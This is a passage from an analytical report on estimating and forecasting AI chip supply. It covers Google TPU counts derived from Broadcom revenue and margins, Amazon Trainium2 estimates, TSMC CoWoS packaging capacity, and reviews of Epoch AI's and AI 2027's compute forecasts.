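At a 60% margin, a TPU that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Adding 60% to the cost instead would give $1,600, and dividing revenue by that price would overestimate the number of chips by 56%.

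The evidence on Broadcom's margin for custom chips comes mostly from remarks on earnings calls. In early 2024 Hock Tan said custom chips could earn margins similar to Broadcom's overall margin, then about 75%. During 2025 the company said the chips earned less than that, and UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50%. Epoch AI uses 50–65%. A v6e that costs $1,750 to make would sell for $3,500 at a 50% margin and $5,000 at 65%.

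| TPU | Cost to Broadcom | Price to Google | Median price | TPUs for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 370,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 167,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 244,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 83,000 |

A billion dollars buys almost three times as many v6es as v7s. As with wafers, the difference in total computing power is much smaller. The v6es provide about 227,000 H100-equivalents and the v7s about 194,000.

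Estimates of the v7's price differ. One semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000, while two other reports gave $12,000 and $13,000. At $8,000, a billion dollars would buy 125,000 chips, 50% more than in the table.

Putting the steps together for fiscal 2025:

$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.9 = $11.7 billion

About 87% of the TPUs in Epoch AI's 2025 data were v6es. If all the others were v7s, the average price was about $5,100 and Google bought 2.3 million TPUs. If they were all v5ps, the average price was about $4,350 and Google bought 2.7 million. Epoch AI's own count of 2.35 million falls in this range. The comparison is loose because Broadcom's fiscal year began two months before the calendar year.

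### The January 2026 revision

After feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates. The revision raised estimated computing power by 36%, the number of units by 5.3% and total cost by 2.7%.

Most of the change came from assuming faster switches to newer versions, including the switch from the v6e to the v7 in the third quarter of 2025. Because newer TPUs cost more, this assumption alone would have reduced the number of chips estimated from the same revenue. But Epoch AI also lowered the profit margins it assumed, from 50–70% to 50–65% for the years after fiscal 2023 and by more for 2023, which reduced the estimated price per chip and so raised the number of chips. The two changes nearly cancelled out in the unit count.

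They did not cancel out in computing power, because the newer chips provide more of it per dollar. The revised figures imply 29% more computing power per TPU and 32% more per dollar. Much of the revision concerned the earlier switch from the v5e to the v6e, which evidently brought a large gain, so the increase is consistent with the v6e doing slightly better per dollar than the newer v7.

Broadcom's reported revenue had not changed. A forecaster with a reliable revenue figure can still be wrong about computing power by a third, which matters when comparing companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, and attributes its lead to TPUs.

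### When Broadcom's revenue no longer matches Google's TPUs

The method worked fairly well while Broadcom had one dominant customer for custom chips. Broadcom's AI chip revenue has since grown to $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, according to StorageNewsletter (2026). Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* gives a forecast of $21.7 billion for the next quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. Shipments to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are all growing.

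Errors in Google's share now have a larger effect on the estimate. HSBC estimated that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. If custom chips were still 65% of the $16.7 billion, using last year's 90% instead of 78% would add $1.3 billion to the estimate of Google's spending, or about 110,000 v7s in one quarter. Google's share also leaves out Anthropic's TPUs.

MediaTek's TPUs won't show up in Broadcom's revenue. Adding MediaTek's revenue may not fix the count, since Google buys the v8t's memory itself. Suppose a complete TPU is worth $12,000 but MediaTek bills Google for only $4,000 of it. A billion dollars of MediaTek revenue would then represent 250,000 TPUs, but dividing by the full price would give only about 83,000.

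Google has also started selling its chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google rents out TPUs, sells them for use in customers' own data centers, and sells them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Google first included outside sales in its cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If Broadcom sells a TPU to Google and Google sells it to a customer, both companies record revenue for the same chip, so a forecaster has to count only one of the two sales.

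The prices differ too. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems for $84 billion in 2027. At $12,000 per TPU, that would be 7 million TPUs, almost all of the 8 million that DIGITIMES expects Google to ship that year. The $84 billion more likely covers complete systems and Google's profit as well as the chips, which would mean fewer TPUs. Epoch AI plans to adjust its TPU costs to reflect what all customers pay.

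### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon owns Annapurna Labs, the company that designs its accelerators. Amazon's outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, earn much less from each project than Broadcom does from TPUs.

Amazon's own revenue doesn't help much either, because the published figures can't be divided by a price per Trainium to estimate how many were made. In April 2026, Amazon put its chip business at an annual revenue rate of over $20 billion, but that included its Graviton CPUs and Nitro chips (Amazon, 2026). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the rate would be about $50 billion if the business sold its chips outright, as other chip companies do (Amazon, 2026).

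Epoch AI therefore started by estimating how many Trainium2s were running at two data center sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi, using satellite data and Amazon's statements. Both sites are part of Amazon's Project Rainier. In early January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of about 2.5 million Trainium2s in total.

A month later, on 5 February, Amazon (2026) announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times as high, and Epoch AI cut it to 1.4 million in March.

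The announcement also needs some interpretation. The wording on the earnings call was "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the count seems to date from February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI thinks these points might add an error of about 10%.

### Why the data-center estimate was too high

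Epoch AI later published a model of the same data-center evidence:

total = Trainium2s at the two sites ÷ (sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s)

It estimated 714,000 chips at New Carlisle and 320,000 at Madison, just over a million together. It assumed that these were 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s. The midpoints of those ranges give about 1.8 million Trainium2s in total, and the full simulation gave 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3–2.7 million.

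The two shares account for most of the uncertainty in the total. With one million chips at the sites, the lowest shares give a total of 2.5 million and the highest give 1.35 million. Epoch AI described Anthropic's share as a rough guess.

However, that guess may have been reasonable. Amazon has since said that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than a million Trainium2s, which would be at least 71% of 1.4 million. The count at the sites is also uncertain. Amazon announced in February that Project Rainier had 500,000 or more chips, and it often uses that name for New Carlisle alone. Replacing 714,000 with 500,000 in the model, with everything else at the midpoints, gives a total of 1.41 million. This result is only suggestive, since 500,000 is a minimum and may have been out of date.

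A second disclosure makes the lower total more believable. In April 2026 Amazon said it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips of all kinds over the previous 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. Epoch AI's revised quarterly figures imply about 1.27 million Trainium2s over roughly the same period, or 60% of the 2.1 million. If those figures are scaled up to match the original 2.5 million, they come to 2.26 million, which is more than the 2.1 million Amazon gave for all its AI chips, including the Nvidia GPUs it bought.

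### The packaging forecast that fitted

In February 2025, a year before Amazon's announcement, Morgan Stanley used CoWoS allocations to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 in 2024, which brings the total to 1.4 million.

| Source | Evidence | Trainium2s by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Data centers | 2.5 million |
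| Epoch AI, later model | Data centers | 1.9 million (1.3–2.7 million) |
| Morgan Stanley's forecast, plus 2024 | Packaging | 1.4 million |
| Amazon, February 2026 | Disclosure | over 1.4 million |

The match is slightly less exact than it looks, because Morgan Stanley was forecasting chips made rather than delivered. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, production exceeded deliveries by about 11% in 2025, so 1.1 million chips made would mean about 1 million delivered. That is still far closer than the data-center estimate.

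The forecast is harder to reconcile with the wafer numbers behind it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (2025), Morgan Stanley assigned 30,000 wafers to Trainium2 and 16,000 to Trainium3. Tom's Hardware doesn't specify the type of wafer, but the total of 688,000 for all companies is almost the same as the bank's later figure for 2025 CoWoS demand. If these were packaging wafers, each would have to hold 37 Trainium2s to match the forecast. Epoch AI's figures imply only about 25, so 30,000 wafers would yield about 750,000 chips.

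Trainium3 may explain the difference. If TSMC used all 46,000 wafers for Trainium2, at 25 chips per wafer, it would have made 1.15 million chips. In that case, the bank was roughly right about how many wafers Amazon would get, but wrong about which chip they would be used for and too optimistic about packages per wafer, and the last two errors cancelled out. There is no direct evidence for this, but Amazon said that Trainium3 only began shipping at the start of 2026.

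The bank's other forecasts for 2025 give a better idea of how much to trust the method:

| | Forecast for 2025 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 1.1 million chips | about 1.1 million delivered |
| Trainium3 | 180,000 chips | shipping began in early 2026 |
| Google's TPUs | 85,000 wafers for the v6 | 81,000 for all TPUs (Epoch AI) |
| Nvidia | 535,000 wafers | about 370,000 (Kuo) |

The TPU forecast was good, while the Nvidia forecast was about 45% too high if Kuo was right. TSMC may have packaged some Trainium3s in late 2025, but 180,000 looks like too many. The Trainium2 result shows that a packaging forecast can be more accurate than a data-center estimate for a custom chip, but not that it usually is, and people remember this forecast because it turned out to be right.

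Amazon was also easier to estimate than Google because it mostly used one accelerator in 2025 and its wafers weren't mixed with another company's switch chips.

### Power use and capital spending

Other estimates start from electricity use. In 2024 Epoch AI took a SemiAnalysis report that Google's TPU data centers drew more than 1 gigawatt and converted that figure to about 650,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the whole TPU fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPU v4. If the fleet had been 50% more efficient, the same electricity would have supported 975,000. Electricity use therefore gives only a rough estimate of computing power, and an even less reliable estimate of the number of chips.

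An AI data center typically draws about twice the combined power rating of its chips, according to Epoch AI, because the other equipment in the servers, the network and the building also uses power. If each chip is rated at 500 watts, a 1-gigawatt site holds about 1 million chips. Dividing the site's power by the chip rating alone would give 2 million.

Capital spending is an even less direct measure of chip production. Google's $12–13 billion of TPUs in 2025 was about 14% of its capital spending. SemiAnalysis estimated that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so 1.1 million of them cost $4.4 billion, or 3% of the $132 billion that Amazon spent on property and equipment that year. Assuming a share of 6% instead would double the estimated number of chips. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. Epoch AI finds the capital spending of Microsoft and Meta more useful, since both rely mainly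 on Nvidia for AI computing.

Spending can also rise without any more chips. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Jassy said the main reason was the higher cost of memory, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*.

### A procedure for combining methods

SemiAnalysis sells a model that counts every accelerator twice. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator Model* estimates how many chips the booked wafers, packaging and memory could make, separately tracks how many were shipped, and then reconciles the two. A forecaster with only public data can do something similar:

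1. Make sure the estimates count the same thing. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, but only about 300,000 were probably Trainium2s. The rest were older chips with about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power.

2. List the inputs that the estimates share. Epoch AI calculates its TPU wafers from its own TPU sales data, so its 81,000 wafers can't confirm its 2.35 million TPUs. Even the revenue method is not fully separate from packaging, because the price of a TPU includes an estimate of CoWoS costs that draws on reports of capacity allocation. Morgan Stanley also forecast $3.6 billion of Trainium sales for 2025, according to the investment firm BOND. At $4,000 each that would be 900,000 chips, which looks like support for the bank's 1.1 million but comes from the same analysts.

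3. Compare ranges before central estimates. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges span a factor of about two, so a gap of 30% between two methods may mean very little. The range in its later Trainium2 model included 1.4 million, even though the central estimate was well above it.

4. When the estimates disagree, look for the reason before averaging them. Averaging 2.5 million and 1.4 million Trainium2s gives 1.95 million, still almost 40% too high. It would have been better to ask how many wafers 2.5 million chips need. If four-fifths of them were made in 2025, at 25 per wafer, Amazon would have used 80,000 wafers, as many as Google and far more than the 46,000 Morgan Stanley expected. For TPUs in 2027, an unnamed expert in Third Bridge's *Google* expects Google to deploy 3–4 million, while DIGITIMES expects it to ship 8 million. Some of that gap may be TPUs for other companies, or one forecast may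 simply be older. An average of just under 6 million would hide the question.

5. Give the most weight to a direct disclosure, after checking what it counts. Nvidia's "6 million" Blackwells were dies, and Amazon's 1.4 million covers one chip up to early February. Disclosures also come irregularly. Amazon's results for the second quarter of 2026 gave a new revenue rate for its chip business, over $25 billion a year, but no number of chips (Amazon (2026)). An estimate for the rest of that year has to start from the February and April counts and add later production, using packaging, data centers or whatever other evidence is available.

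## Forecasting future chip supply from packaging plans

TSMC's packaging plans now run to 2028, and forecasters use them to project how much AI computing power the industry will add. To turn the packaging formula into a forecast, they replace each quantity with its growth:

growth in computing power = growth in packaging wafers × change in packages per wafer × change in performance per package

This version assumes that packaging yield and the share of wafers used for accelerators stay the same. If either changes, it adds another factor.

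### Counting larger chips twice

Suppose TSMC doubles its wafers in a year while its customers move from a chip like the H200 to one like the B300. Packages per wafer fall from 27 to 14, and each package goes from 1 H100-equivalent to 2.53:

2 × (14 ÷ 27) × 2.53 = 2.6

Leaving out the middle term and multiplying wafer growth by the full gain per chip gives 5.1, but this counts the larger chip twice. Much of the B300's extra speed comes from its second logic die, which takes up space on the packaging wafer, so fewer packages fit on each wafer.

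Nvidia's sales show how large the error can be. The table converts GPU sales from Epoch AI's data to wafers, using 27 Hoppers per wafer with a 97% yield, or 14 Blackwells with a 90% yield.

| Nvidia | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging wafers | 41,000 | 76,000 | × 1.9 |
| Working GPUs per wafer | 26.2 | 13.6 | × 0.52 |
| H100-equivalents per GPU | 0.78 | 2.30 | × 2.9 |
| H100-equivalents sold | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | × 2.9 |

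Nvidia sold slightly fewer GPUs than a year earlier, but their total computing power was 2.9 times as high. Multiplying wafer growth by the gain in computing power per GPU would have given an increase of 5.5 times. The gain per GPU was above 2.5 times partly because about a quarter of the GPUs Nvidia sold in the earlier quarter were H20s, which are slowed-down chips.

### Epoch AI's forecast of August 2024

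In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the largest AI training runs could keep growing fourfold every year until 2030. Chip supply was one of four possible limits it considered, along with electric power, data and communication delays.

Epoch AI projected that GPU production would grow by 30–100% a year, the same range as recent CoWoS expansions. TSMC had announced that its CoWoS capacity would grow by 60% a year through 2026. Demand forecasts were similar. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year, which Epoch AI reduced to about 35% to allow for rising prices. It likewise reduced AMD's forecast for data-center chips from 70% to 60%.

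The forecast avoided the double count. According to a note, the growth rate applies to dies of a fixed size, so the number of chips will grow more slowly if designers put several dies in each chip.

In Epoch AI's median case, there would be enough chips by 2030 for a single training run to use 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20–400 million. The world's total would be several times larger, because Epoch AI assumed that one lab would own 10–40% of all AI chips and use about 80% of its share for training. If the lab owned 25%, the median would imply about 500 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

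Such a wide range is hard to avoid over six years, because growth of 30% a year multiplies annual production by about 5 in that time, while growth of 100% a year multiplies it by 64.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's forecast of April 2025 is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast within a few years. Dean expected TSMC to beat its 60% plan and double packaging capacity every year. The forecast then divides by 1.2 for harder manufacturing, such as lower yields and time lost converting production lines, and multiplies by 1.35 for better chips:

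2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.65

1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.25

The world's stock would therefore grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

Dean's 1.35 is the yearly gain in performance per unit of die area, so larger dies aren't counted twice. But packages can grow faster than the dies inside them. At Dean's projected rate, Rubin has 2.5 times the H100's computing power per unit of die area, but only 1.8 times as much per packaging wafer if a wafer fits 8 Rubin packages instead of 27 H100 packages. Dean's deduction for harder manufacturing, a factor of 1.2 a year or 1.7 over three years, could cover this gap, although Dean introduced it for other reasons.

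The forecast starts from an estimate that Nvidia made about 60% of the 5 million H100-equivalents produced in 2024. According to Dean's notes, a report on chip purchases implied about 3 million for Nvidia, and Dean estimated another 2 million for Google, Amazon, AMD, Meta and Microsoft without giving a breakdown. As a rough check, Dean compared Nvidia's $100 billion of chip revenue with about $180 billion of worldwide spending on AI chips, which gives 56%.

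Dean's estimate that Nvidia had a 60% share in 2024 is close to the 63% in Epoch AI's later data, which give 3.3 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 2.0 million for Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei combined. But 60% looks wrong for 2023. It leaves 0.8 million H100-equivalents for other designers, which Dean attributed mostly to Google, while Epoch AI's data show only about 0.2 million for Google's TPUs that year. Dean's starting stock was therefore too large.

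### What happened in 2025 and 2026

On the capacity estimates used earlier, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew by a factor of 1.8–2.1 in 2025 and is expected to grow by a factor of about 1.9 in 2026. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range and close to Dean's doubling before the deduction. TSMC's announced growth rate of 60% a year was far too low. Starting from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, that rate would have given 59,000 by the end of 2026, less than half of the 130,000 now expected.

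Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that newly installed computing power grew 2.7 times in 2025. It also estimates that the total sold worldwide tripled that year to about 20 million H100-equivalents. The other figures in its column below follow from those two.

| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million |
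| Added in 2025 | 11 million | 13 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Growth in yearly additions | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |

Dean's figure for the stock at the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, partly because an overestimate of the starting stock offset an underestimate of growth.

Without the deduction for harder manufacturing, Dean's method would have given 2 × 1.35 = 2.7, exactly Epoch AI's figure. A match that close involves some luck, but the deduction wasn't needed in 2025 because CoWoS-L yields were improving. It may be needed later because TSMC plans to go from interposers of 5.5 reticles to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

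Epoch AI's 2024 median of 500 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030 also looks reachable so far. Getting there from 20 million at the end of 2025 would take growth of 1.9 times a year, well below the tripling in 2025.

Growth may be slowing, though. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin. Its January estimate was 3.3-fold a year, based on data going back to 2022 that included the surge of 2023. A two-year forecast of the computing power added each quarter would be 74% higher with 3.3-fold annual growth than with 2.5-fold.

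The last term in the formula also depends on the measure of performance used. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The first measure accounts for memory and the links between chips, so a forecast in H100-equivalents may understate how much more work the new chips can do.

Both forecasts assumed that logic wafers would stay plentiful, and neither predicted the 3 nm shortage of 2026. Dean thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. Epoch AI thought it plausible that GPUs would come to dominate TSMC's most advanced lines but left that out of its main projection.

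### How the TPU forecasts changed

Analysts have revised their forecasts for Google's TPUs sharply, which makes them a useful test of what packaging plans can predict.

| Forecast made | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 and January 2026, analysts | 3–4 million | 5 million | – |
| February 2026, UBS | 3.7 million | – | – |
| July 2026, Fubon | – | – | 12–15 million |
| Autumn 2026, DIGITIMES | 3.4 million, implied | 8.0 million | – |
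| November 2026, Kuo | – | 8–9 million | 14–15 million |

Kuo's figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?* and the UBS figure from MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026). The 2026 forecast hardly changed, while the 2027 forecast rose by 60–80% in less than a year.

The 2026 forecast still looks plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. If shipments grow by 30% in the fourth quarter, as Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to, the total for the year would be about 2.8 million, including Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the first quarter. The 800,000 v8t chips that Morgan Stanley forecast for MediaTek would bring the total to 3.6 million, if MediaTek delivers them on time.

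New capacity plans explain little of the revision for 2027. The Taiwanese broker's February forecast implied that TSMC could process about 1.86 million wafers in 2027, and the later figures give 1.98 million, only 6% more. If Google's share of the wafers had stayed the same, this increase would have raised the forecast from 5 million TPUs to 5.3 million.

Demand explains more, because new orders can give Google a larger share of the wafers. SemiAnalysis saw large upward revisions to 2026 TPU orders as early as August 2025 and attributed them to Google's decision to sell TPU systems to other companies. In April 2026, Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic*.

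Epoch AI lists the TPU v7's power rating as 960 watts, and an AI data center draws about twice the combined rating of its chips, so 3.5 gigawatts would run about 1.8 million TPUs. That is roughly half of the 3–4 million added to the 2027 forecast. This is an upper estimate of the deal's effect, since Anthropic may receive some of the chips after 2027 and analysts may already have expected part of the order.

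Supplies of other parts matter too. The US bank added 1.1 million v8t chips to its forecast because MediaTek had secured more substrates. Some of these may be the same chips as the 1.8 million for Anthropic, since Anthropic's order increases Google's demand for TPUs and the extra substrates let MediaTek make more of them, so the two figures can't simply be added.

A forecast can also rise because analysts assume more chips per wafer. At 16 per wafer, 5 million TPUs need about 313,000 wafers. At 20 per wafer, which some analysts assume for the v8t, 8.5 million TPUs need 425,000 wafers, so 70% more chips would take only 36% more wafers. No analyst has published a breakdown of the revision, so it's unclear how much of it came from assuming more chips per wafer.

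Broadcom's outlook is consistent with the higher forecast. Hock Tan said the company's AI business could double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Doubling the 2.8 million TPUs estimated for 2026 gives 5.6 million, close to the 5.5 million v8i chips that analysts expect from Broadcom. But Broadcom's other customers are growing too, and revenue can double even if the number of TPUs doesn't.

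The change in package size matters again for 2028. Jacobs, in *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028*, reports that the Taiwanese broker Fubon expects the TPU v9 to have four compute dies and Google to need more than twice as much manufacturing capacity as in 2027. TPU production would grow by only 59%, from 8.5 million in 2027 to 13.5 million in 2028. If Fubon's 2027 figure is also about 8.5 million, each TPU would need at least a quarter more capacity in 2028 than in 2027.

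### Why the near future is easier to predict

TSMC can't expand its packaging lines without new machines. Chen reported lead times of at least seven to nine months, so a machine ordered in December 2026 would arrive between July and September 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would then have to install and test it. Most of the capacity for the first half of 2027 must therefore come from machines that TSMC already has or has ordered. Equipment makers know about those orders, so their figures for the next two or three quarters are partly counts of machines already ordered.

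Capacity further ahead depends on orders that TSMC can still change. Until about spring 2027, it can still add machines for the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI reports a plan for 260,000 wafers a month in 2028, which TSMC has plenty of time to revise. According to TecnoAndroid, part of that expansion would be in Arizona, where TSMC has no packaging lines yet.

It takes longer to build a packaging plant than to add machines to one. TSMC opened a plant in 2023 with room for up to 83,000 wafers a month, so it could add machines for some time without waiting for construction. Eastmoney reports that crews are now working around the clock at almost all of TSMC's new plants, so the company may have less spare room than it did.

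Early equipment orders don't settle future capacity either. In October 2024, TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC had already ordered equipment for 2026. TechSpot put planned capacity for that year at 140,000–150,000 wafers a month, up from an original plan of 100,000–120,000. Forecasts then fell, with DIGITIMES's as low as 88,000. In late 2025, Morgan Stanley raised its estimate from 100,000 to 120,000–130,000 because TSMC had decided to expand its 3 nm production, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*.

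The table compares the midpoints of these and two other forecasts with the latest estimates.

| Capacity at the end of | Forecast made | Wafers a month | Latest estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | August 2024, Epoch AI | 33,000–35,000 | 37,500 | −9% |
| 2025 | October 2024, TrendForce | 80,000 | 70,000 | +14% |
| 2026 | Late 2025, iTiger | 120,000–130,000 | 130,000 | −4% |
| 2026 | June 2025, DIGITIMES | 88,000 | 130,000 | −32% |
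| 2026 | 2024, TechSpot | 140,000–150,000 | 130,000 | +12% |

The forecasts made about a year ahead or less were off by no more than 15%. Those made 18 months or more ahead ranged from 32% too low to 12% too high. Five forecasts are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with the lead times.

### Stating the range

Forecasters need to specify what they are counting and for what date. By the end of 2025, for example, about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

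The next table gives a range for growth from 2026 to 2027 in the computing power of the accelerators TSMC packages. It adds a factor for the wafers that server processors will use.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in TSMC's wafers | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| Change in accelerators' share of wafers | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Growth in computing power per wafer | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.60 |
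| Growth in computing power | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The range for wafers comes from the published capacity forecasts for the end of 2026 and 2027. The range for computing power per wafer relies more on judgement. A complete switch from the B300 to Rubin would multiply it by about 1.4 at Dean's projected speed, but Nvidia will keep making Blackwells for a while.

The three factors are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. If their errors are independent, a more reasonable range is about 1.7 to 2.6 times. This is the growth that packaging would allow, so a shortage of memory or 3 nm wafers could make actual growth lower.

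Spending provides a separate check. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 70% more spending would buy about 2.2 times as much computing power. If spending grew by only 30% in 2027, it would buy 1.7 times as much, which is the bottom of the range. TSMC might then have more packaging capacity than its customers could afford to use.

Forecasts for 2028 and beyond need wider ranges and have to include more packaging outside TSMC. According to TecnoAndroid, Taiwanese analysts expect Intel's EMIB-T capacity to reach the equivalent of 40,000–45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028, or about 16% of TSMC's planned capacity.

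Forecast errors in successive years are also likely to go in the same direction. If weak demand leads TSMC to order fewer machines for 2028, it will probably order fewer for 2029 as well. In a simulation that draws each year's growth independently, fast and slow years tend to cancel out, so the range for 2030 will be too narrow. Drawing one growth rate for the whole period avoids this, but it can make the range too wide because actual growth will vary from year to year.
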